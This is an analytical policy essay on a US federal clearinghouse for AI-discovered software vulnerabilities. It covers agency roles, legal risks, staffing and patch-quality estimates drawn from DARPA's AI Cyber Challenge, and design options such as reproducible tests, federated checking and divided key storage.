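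Moussouris objects to Treasury's role because researchers and vendors have spent decades building trust with CERT/CC and also know CISA, whereas Treasury has no experience coordinating the response to flaws. Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor would rather restaff CISA and let it do the job Congress gave it. Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, which explains Treasury's interest but is a weak reason for it to lead a program that also covers water and hospitals.

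The Defense Department sponsors SEI, which raises a different concern. K&L Gates notes that federally funded research centers have to avoid conflicts of interest and generally can't compete with private companies, which makes SEI a sensible place to keep sensitive reports. But SEI also has to disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. The NSA is part of the Defense Department and uses some software flaws for spying, so a finder may want to know whether the NSA can see a report before a patch exists, and the executive order doesn't settle that.

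### A store of unpatched flaws

Moussouris also warns that Gold Eagle could attract attackers by collecting unpatched flaws in one place. CERT/CC already held such reports in VINCE, but the danger grows if AI companies start sending their findings in bulk. Moussouris cites a recent security lapse at CISA, where keys to the agency's Amazon cloud services sat in a public code repository for six months.

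A White House official told reporters in July that Gold Eagle's administrators were building a way to distribute reports of flaws without leaks. An intruder could still read the reports before they go out. Screening could limit what an intruder finds if Gold Eagle deletes the reports it rejects, but a rejected report may describe a real flaw that didn't meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure.

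### Legal exposure for banks

A bank that submits a flaw in its own software is admitting a weakness. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that this could expose the bank to regulators or lawsuits. Treasury's role leading the clearinghouse may make banks more nervous, because the department includes the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, although the office operates independently.

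The usual answer is the 2015 sharing law, but it may not cover every submission. K&L Gates warns that companies shouldn't assume a report sent through a university-run platform counts as sharing with the federal government. A bank's lawyers therefore care about the order of the steps, which determines who receives the report first.

The law's protection also lasts only until December 11. An official told reporters in July that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged". Wiley suggests that contracts with participants could provide some protection if the law lapses or doesn't apply. A contract could limit how the government uses a report, but it couldn't stop a bank's customers from suing.

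Individual researchers have even less protection. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but any administration can change that policy, and it doesn't bind companies or state prosecutors.

### Overlap with private clearinghouses

By the time Gold Eagle opened, several companies and nonprofits had started similar projects. The Linux Foundation's Akrites coordinates disclosure for open-source software, with support from Anthropic and Microsoft. Chainguard's Athena organizes findings with partners that include Cisco and JPMorgan Chase. IBM and Red Hat sell fixes through Lightwell. Noah Ringler, who used to lead AI policy at the Department of Homeland Security, doesn't see why the government needed a separate clearinghouse when it could have given existing ones more resources.

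CISA replies that Gold Eagle supplements this work and doesn't replace it. Chainguard's Dan Lorenc hopes the clearinghouses can cooperate. He doubts many finders will go to the government first. But he thinks the government would be the right place to take a flaw that needs national coordination, as the one in Tarn might.

This division of labor works only if the clearinghouses can tell when they are handling the same flaw. Otherwise Tarn's volunteers could receive the same report from Akrites, Athena and Gold Eagle, even if each had removed its own duplicates.

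### Too few people to fix flaws

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that Gold Eagle "risks optimizing the wrong bottleneck", because coordination doesn't provide engineers or time to install updates. In the scanning example, better coordination raises the number of known flaws from 99 to 300, all of which need fixing. But an official described a team of government and industry engineers who would help with fixes. If the team is large enough to write patches for projects like Tarn, it could be the most useful part of the program.

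CERT/CC may not have enough analysts either. Suppose Gold Eagle receives 1,000 reports a month and correctly rejects 800 of them. If CERT/CC can coordinate only 100 of the other 200, the backlog still grows by 100 cases a month. Moussouris warned in August that CERT/CC didn't have the money for enough analysts and that reports could wait for weeks or months.

Lorenc thinks the concern about validation is out of date because people using the latest models have become much better at separating real flaws from false ones. If he is right, Gold Eagle will reject fewer reports, and CERT/CC will need even more analysts.

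Gold Eagle also can't tell every organization what to fix first. Moussouris argues that two or three of the four factors in CISA's June directive depend on the organization. Internet exposure clearly does, since a console may be reachable from the internet at one utility and not at another. But whether a flaw is in CISA's catalog of exploited flaws is the same for everyone. Gold Eagle could usefully tell utilities that attackers are using a flaw, and let each decide when it can stop its pumps to install the fix.

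### The White House AI task force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026, a week after meeting the leaders of the largest US AI companies. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, reports that it will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. It deals with the same companies as Gold Eagle but has a much wider purpose. Trump says its job is to make sure that America continues to lead in "Super Intelligence", his name for AI (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026).

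CISA has had no visible part in the task force, though the executive order still gives it a role in Gold Eagle and CISA's staff may be advising the task force privately. The two efforts risk separating. Suppose Anthropic notices criminals using its model to attack consoles through Tarn and reports this only through the task force's planned channel. Intelligence officials would learn about the criminals, but CERT/CC might not know that it needs to contact Tarn's volunteers.

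The task force could also help Gold Eagle, for instance by persuading more AI companies to submit their findings. CISA would then need enough people to handle them. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, notes that CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director since Trump returned to office and that the White House has proposed cutting another $700 million from CISA's budget. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who led CISA's response to vulnerabilities, was due to start another job in November, according to *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Her successor will probably have to manage the move to VINCE-NT while Gold Eagle's reports arrive.

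## Designing a clearinghouse for machine-scale discovery

Gold Eagle's managers haven't said how many reports they expect or how many people will handle them. A rough calculation shows where a clearinghouse would run short of people and which design choices would help.

### A capacity model

Suppose a clearinghouse receives 10,000 reports a month. If 40% are duplicates, 6,000 distinct reports remain. If 30% of those are wrong, that leaves 4,200 real flaws. The rates are assumptions, but the volume isn't extreme. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) counted 16,949 new CVE records in October 2026.

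The table assumes that each person works 150 hours a month.

| Work | Number | Hours each | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every distinct report by hand | 6,000 | 4 | 160 |
| Review the real flaws after machines have reproduced them | 4,200 | 0.5 | 14 |
| Fix the real flaws | 4,200 | 20 | 560 |

Automated checking therefore cuts the number of people needed from 160 to 14. The figure of 14 is optimistic, because it assumes that machines sort every report correctly. If the automated checks are inconclusive for one distinct report in ten, people have to check those 600 by hand. That takes another 16 people and brings the total to 30, which is still far fewer than 160.

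Fixing the flaws takes 560 engineers either way. Most of them would work for the software's makers or volunteer for a project like Tarn, the image library, so the clearinghouse can't assign them more work. In May, Anthropic likewise blamed slow fixes on limited human capacity to check, report, patch and deploy.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

AI could reduce the 20 hours per fix by writing the patches. The largest public test of this was DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. In the final, seven teams' systems worked on real open-source projects for about 143 hours without human help. The organizers had planted 63 flaws in the projects. Teams earned up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to six for a patch. They also earned points for judging other people's reports and for linking the evidence about each flaw.

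According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes, at an average cost of about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task as any single success, so triggering, patching and linking one flaw counts as three tasks. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, or about $6,600 for each of the 43 planted and 11 real flaws they patched. A single team would have spent less, because the seven teams often patched the same flaws.

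The systems were worse at patching real flaws than planted ones. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the final, counts 25 real flaws found and 12 patched, or 48%. The teams patched 80% of the planted flaws they found. The planted flaws weren't especially hard, since a simple AI patching tool could fix about half of them.

Some of the real findings also turned out not to matter. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* describes how outside engineers reproduced 27 candidate issues before anyone reported them. Some projects had already fixed theirs, and others didn't consider the problem a security flaw. For example, Apache POI, a library that reads office documents, warns users to expect errors of any type when it processes a file, so a file that causes an error doesn't count as a vulnerability.

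### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

An automatic check typically builds the patched program, confirms that the triggering input no longer works, and runs the project's own tests. Zhang and colleagues had experts review patches that had passed such checks. The experts rejected 20 of 53 from one general-purpose tool and 26 of 57 from another. Some patches hid the crash without removing its cause. Others broke something the tests didn't cover, such as the colors at the edge of an image. Even among the more accurate competition systems, 16% to 21% of patches were wrong.

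In this experiment, one tool, Claude Code, produced its 33 correct patches for $119.53 in model usage, or less than $4 each. Reviewing its output took a person-week. At $100 an hour, the review would cost about $4,000, more than 30 times as much as generating the patches.

Suppose every flaw in the capacity model arrives with a proposed patch, and a maintainer needs five hours to review, test and release it. If 38% of the patches are wrong and the maintainer spends 20 hours replacing each one, the work takes about 350 engineers instead of 560. If only 16% are wrong, it takes about 230. Better patches would save far more labor than further improvements in checking reports, but repair would still need many more people than checking.

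This assumes that reviewers catch every wrong patch, but they will miss some. People also write bad fixes. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not completely remove the vulnerability.

Later results are mostly better. After the competition, one team's system found 62 flaws in 26 projects, and maintainers had patched 36 of them when Woeste wrote. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports a review of 630 AI-written patches in which 20% to 40% were wrong despite passing automated checks. Choosing among patches from several systems matched or beat the best single system. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its partners had rolled back only 0.53% of the fixes from its repair service. That rate is low, but a patch that hides a crash without fixing the flaw may never cause enough trouble for anyone to roll it back.

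Across 213 tasks from 32 projects, *PatchBench* (2026) tries to detect patches that a model has memorized from the official fix. A clearinghouse can avoid this problem by judging repair tools mainly on new flaws.

### Ten design choices

The table lists the failure that each choice answers and what the choice costs.

| Design choice | Failure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A reproducible test with every report | Invalid reports use up analysts' time | Computers that can build thousands of projects |
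| Grouping by root cause | Maintainers receive the same flaw repeatedly | Analysts' time on uncertain matches |
| A proposed patch from the finder | Too few people fix flaws | Review of wrong patches |
| Release rates matched to maintainers' capacity | Reports flood small projects | A growing stock of flaws that maintainers don't know about |
| Federated checking with a thin central index | One center becomes overloaded | Common standards and audits |
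| Default dates for disclosure and declassification | Flaws and warnings stay secret indefinitely | Some flaws become public without a patch |
| Access tied to contribution | Members take more than they give | Records of each member's reports |
| Divided storage | One break-in exposes every report | More complicated access |
| Several funders | A single contract lapses | Slower decisions |
| Published waiting times | Backlogs stay hidden | Consistent record-keeping |

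### Reproducible tests and root causes

A machine can build Tarn and open the researcher's test image, so a fluent report about an imaginary flaw fails at once. Google and GitHub now require such proof in their bug bounty programs, but Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of the requirement's effect. The competition offers better evidence that machines can do the checking, although it also shows how they fail. One planted flaw caused a crash only on the second run, so systems that ran the test once threw away valid evidence. The organizers ran each test 100 times. One project needed about a terabyte of disk space to build, which may have crashed two teams' systems.

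The biggest drawback is that many serious flaws don't crash anything. If PumpView, the water utility's console, lets an ordinary employee change an administrator's settings, the finder can demonstrate this, but a machine can't confirm that it's a flaw unless someone specifies who should have permission. Strictly requiring a test would also exclude people who find clear mistakes but lack the skill to exploit them. A test should get a report checked faster, but people should still review reports without one. Reviewers would also have to check whether the project considers the behavior a flaw, as in the case of Apache POI.

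Once the clearinghouse has tests, it can use them to group reports. When a patch for one Tarn report is ready, a machine applies it and reruns the tests from all the others. If a test no longer triggers the flaw it was written for, its report probably has the same root cause. Four of the seven finalists used a version of this method to avoid submitting redundant patches. Comparing crash messages is quicker but less reliable. In one project, five separate flaws were in the same function and differed only by line number, so some systems treated them as one.

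Grouping can save repair work as well as checking. Those five flaws repeated one mistake, and three teams recognized the pattern and patched some flaws they had never managed to trigger. If each fix in the capacity model removed an average of 1.5 flaws, the number of engineers needed would fall from 560 to about 370. But an analyst may merge two different flaws and close both when the maintainer has fixed only one, which is worse than sending a duplicate. The clearinghouse should keep every test, even from reports it considers duplicates, and run them all again on the finished patch.

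### Patches and release rates

Asking finders to propose patches moves some of the work to those with the most computing power. Anthropic labels the candidate patches it sends so maintainers know where each came from. Lbath and colleagues report that maintainers accepted 69% of the patches from Patch the Planet, a program run by the security company Trail of Bits. But only 24% of the 2,118 flaws the program reported had fixes, so a high acceptance rate doesn't mean that most reported flaws get fixed.

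*After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) gives two reasons to expect less from automatic patches than the calculation above suggests. The expensive part of a repair is often working out what else it might break, adapting it to older versions and getting customers to upgrade. The cheapest fixes also get done first, which leaves flaws in a program's basic design, and those are often the most valuable to attackers. If Sistany is right, the average remaining fix will take longer than 20 hours. He has no breakdown of repair costs to prove it, but the argument is plausible.

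If a clearinghouse released findings only as fast as maintainers could handle them, it would at least avoid making their backlog unmanageable. The evidence for this is indirect. Lbath and colleagues compared programs by how they deliver reports.

| Program | Share of reports fixed |
|---|---|
| Project Zero, selected reports, 2019–2021 | 93% |
| Big Sleep, selected reports | 94% |
| syzbot, automated Linux reports, within 90 days | 26% |
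| Anthropic, reviewed by an outside firm | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | 5% |

Programs that sent selected reports did much better than those that sent them in bulk, but the programs also chose different software, and some of Anthropic's reports were recent. The syzbot figures show that maintainers were leaving most bulk reports unfixed before AI discovery began. None of the programs compared slower and faster delivery to the same projects, which a clearinghouse could easily do.

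The drawback of pacing is that unreported flaws accumulate. If maintainers can fix 3,000 of the 4,200 flaws each month, the clearinghouse holds back another 1,200 every month, or 14,400 after a year. Flaws under attack have to skip the queue, as they do in Anthropic's policy.

A better remedy is to pay for more repair. Fixing the extra 1,200 takes 160 engineers, slightly more than the 146 people that automated checking saves. The money would have to reach maintainers, though, and two volunteers with other jobs may not be able to work more hours even if they are paid. Lbath and colleagues recommend that coordinators and funders spend more on review and patches than on further discovery, which seems right.

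### Federated checking and divided storage

Gold Eagle, the Linux Foundation's Akrites and other clearinghouses could divide the 10,000 reports among themselves, while a central index records who is checking what. The CVE Program has spread its work among CNAs in a similar way, but invented flaws have got into its list, so somebody would need to audit the clearinghouses' checks. Rechecking 5% of the 4,200 real flaws by hand would take about six people.

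The index needs very little information. Anthropic's public ledger shows only a hash and a date for each flaw until the maintainer hears about it. The ledger then shows the flaw's status and severity, and names the project only when the disclosure period ends. Such hashes wouldn't catch duplicates, though, because two people describing the same flaw in different words produce different hashes.

The clearinghouses could instead hash a standard fingerprint, such as the project, the function and the type of mistake, but an attacker can guess those. If Tarn has 5,000 functions and the standard lists 50 types of mistake, there are only 250,000 possible fingerprints. An ordinary computer could hash them all in seconds and see which appear in the index. To guard against this, the index would need to mix a secret key into every hash and limit the number of queries. Its operator could still learn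 a great deal. Finders may also disagree about which function is at fault, and so produce different fingerprints for the same flaw.

Federation would also avoid keeping every report in one place. Sistany argues that a list of confirmed, unfixed flaws is more valuable to an attacker than the source code, because the attacker can skip the search. A collection of reproducible tests would be even more dangerous.

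To reduce the risk further, the clearinghouse could encrypt each report and split the key among three organizations, so that opening it takes any two of them. If each has an independent 1% chance of a break-in in a given year, the chance that attackers get into at least two is about 0.03%. Splitting the key this way also protects against outages. If each organization is independently unavailable 5% of the time, at least two are available more than 99% of the time.

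The mathematics of splitting keys is decades old and reliable, but the assumption that the three organizations are independent is much weaker. They may all use the same remote-access software, and one flaw in it could let attackers into all of them. Divided storage also protects archived reports better than active ones, because an analyst has to decrypt a report to work on it and the maintainer needs a readable copy.

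### Default dates

With a default date, someone has to justify a delay as long as the PHP team's. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws and reports them to vendors, allows 120 days. In a sample of 1,417 of its cases, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. Vendors seem to plan around the deadline, which suggests that deadlines work, but that a long one may slow vendors who could finish earlier. Chrome's developers fixed flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026.

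A missed deadline still gives attackers an unpatched flaw, so a clearinghouse would need to grant extensions to maintainers who show progress.

Classified warnings need much earlier declassification dates. Under the executive order on classified information, an official who can't identify an earlier date or event for declassification normally sets it ten years ahead. By then, an attacker's network address is useless. A rule could instead require agencies to release an unclassified version within, say, five working days, unless a senior official signs a specific exception. Officials might sign exceptions routinely, so each agency would also have to publish how many it grants. There is no good evidence yet on whether such a rule would speed up warnings.

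### Access tied to contribution

A clearinghouse can reward accuracy instead of cutting off members who share little or setting them a quota. Finders whose reports usually prove correct could submit them in bulk and have them checked faster, while everyone else submits a few at a time. Warnings would still go to every organization that needs them.

The AI Cyber Challenge tried something similar by reducing the scores of inaccurate teams. A team that was right half the time on a project lost 6% of its points for that project, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. The team Theori got only 32% of its patches right, and the penalty dropped it from second place to third, which cost it $1.5 million in prize money. Theori knew the rules and still submitted bursts of bad patches, so a penalty doesn't stop a team that expects to gain more by submitting them.

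This design would hurt newcomers most. In the first ten months of 2026, people and organizations with no previous credit received 70% of the credits in CVE records that named a finder, so many newcomers presumably have good findings but no track record. A reproducible test would help them, because a machine can check it regardless of who sent it.

### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

Some organizations won't report unless they trust whoever holds the information. Aviation has dealt with this problem for 50 years. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly escaped the same accident after a similar misunderstanding about when to descend. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the rest of the industry.

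The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted pilots to report such near misses, but pilots had good reason not to confide in the agency that could suspend their licenses. So in 1976 NASA, which doesn't regulate pilots, took over collecting the reports, with the FAA's money. The system works like this:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA a report.
2. NASA's analysts read it and may call the reporter for details.
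3. They send back a dated receipt and remove names and other identifying details.
4. NASA warns the FAA and others about urgent hazards and adds selected reports to a public database.

A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can use the receipt to avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA learns of the violation another way. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, and NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

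That is close to the volume in the capacity model, and it suggests a neutral holder can earn trust at scale. The waiver probably matters as much as NASA's neutrality. Automated Indicator Sharing also protects contributors' identities but offered no comparable reward, and few organizations contributed.

The analogy to aviation safety reporting works best for organizations reporting their own failures. If someone breaks into a water utility, a neutral body could remove the utility's name from the report and warn others about the attacker's network address. A bank could report a weakness in its own software without going straight to its regulator. But although the FAA can waive its own penalties, a clearinghouse can't stop a bank's customers from suing, which only Congress or the courts could do.

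The comparison doesn't hold for the flaw in Tarn. A report about a confusing landing chart is still useful without the pilot's name, but a report about the flaw has to name Tarn. Publishing that report could also help attackers, a risk the landing report doesn't carry. NASA can pass on unconfirmed accounts because it is looking for patterns and hazards, while a software maintainer needs to know whether each flaw is real. Many finders of software flaws also want credit, which a system that removes names can't give them.

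### Several funders and published waiting times

The clearinghouse itself could be fairly cheap. Thirty checkers and six auditors at $200,000 each would cost $7.2 million a year, close to what the NVD cost in 2023. Computing would be extra. If six funders each paid $1.2 million a year under contracts that ended in different years, losing one funder would cut the budget by a sixth instead of stopping the service.

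*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that CISA design a system for tracking breaches and then hand routine data collection to a new federally funded research center for continuity. That could keep experienced staff together, but it wouldn't secure the funding. MITRE also operates such centers, and its CVE contract still came within a day of lapsing. The aviation system, however, has lasted since 1976 with the FAA as its main funder, so one funder can be enough if it is dependable.

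Shared funding brings back free riding and the conflicts of interest that CISA cited in arguing against private control of CVE. To limit those conflicts, funders should have no say over individual cases. Even with that rule, six funders may take months to agree on an emergency funding increase when reports double.

Publishing waiting times would let funders see that increase coming and help finders decide whether to send a flaw elsewhere. But the median time to close a report can mislead. Sistany cites data from the security company Qualys showing that the median time to close a vulnerability stayed at nine days while the workload grew by 78%. The median counted only closed cases, so it didn't reflect that teams were closing a smaller share. A clearinghouse should publish how many reports remain open and how old they are.

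Managers can improve almost any such number by rejecting difficult reports or searching less software. Sistany's answer is to publish the rules for counting and the scope of the search next to the result. This makes cheating easier to spot but can't prevent it. The Zero Day Initiative does better still by publishing the dates of each case, which lets outsiders calculate the delays themselves.

### Where the choices conflict

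Wide access conflicts most directly with secrecy. The utility would like a week's notice before having to restart PumpView, but as the PHP case showed, even a vague warning may be enough for someone to find the flaw. Access should therefore stay narrow until a patch is ready, then immediately become as wide as possible, even though that leaves small utilities little time to prepare.

Pacing also conflicts with default disclosure dates. If the deadline starts when a finder reports a flaw, some flaws will become public before the clearinghouse has told the maintainer. If it starts when the maintainer is told, the clearinghouse can hold a flaw indefinitely. A 90-day limit on holding flaws would solve this only temporarily. In the example where maintainers fix 3,000 flaws a month and the backlog grows by 1,200, the wait reaches 90 days after about seven and a half months. Unless someone has paid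 for more repair by then, the clearinghouse has to send maintainers more flaws than they can fix, publish unpatched flaws or hold flaws past the limit.

Other conflicts are easier to manage. Finders can stay anonymous and still build a record of accuracy by reporting under a permanent pseudonym. Grouping reports by rerunning tests requires all of a project's tests to be in one place, which is awkward if several clearinghouses check reports separately. They could assign each project to one clearinghouse, so that the same analysts handle every report about Tarn. Tarn's volunteers would then deal with one organization instead of three. A break-in at that clearinghouse would still expose every open flaw in Tarn, but not those in projects that other clearinghouses handle.
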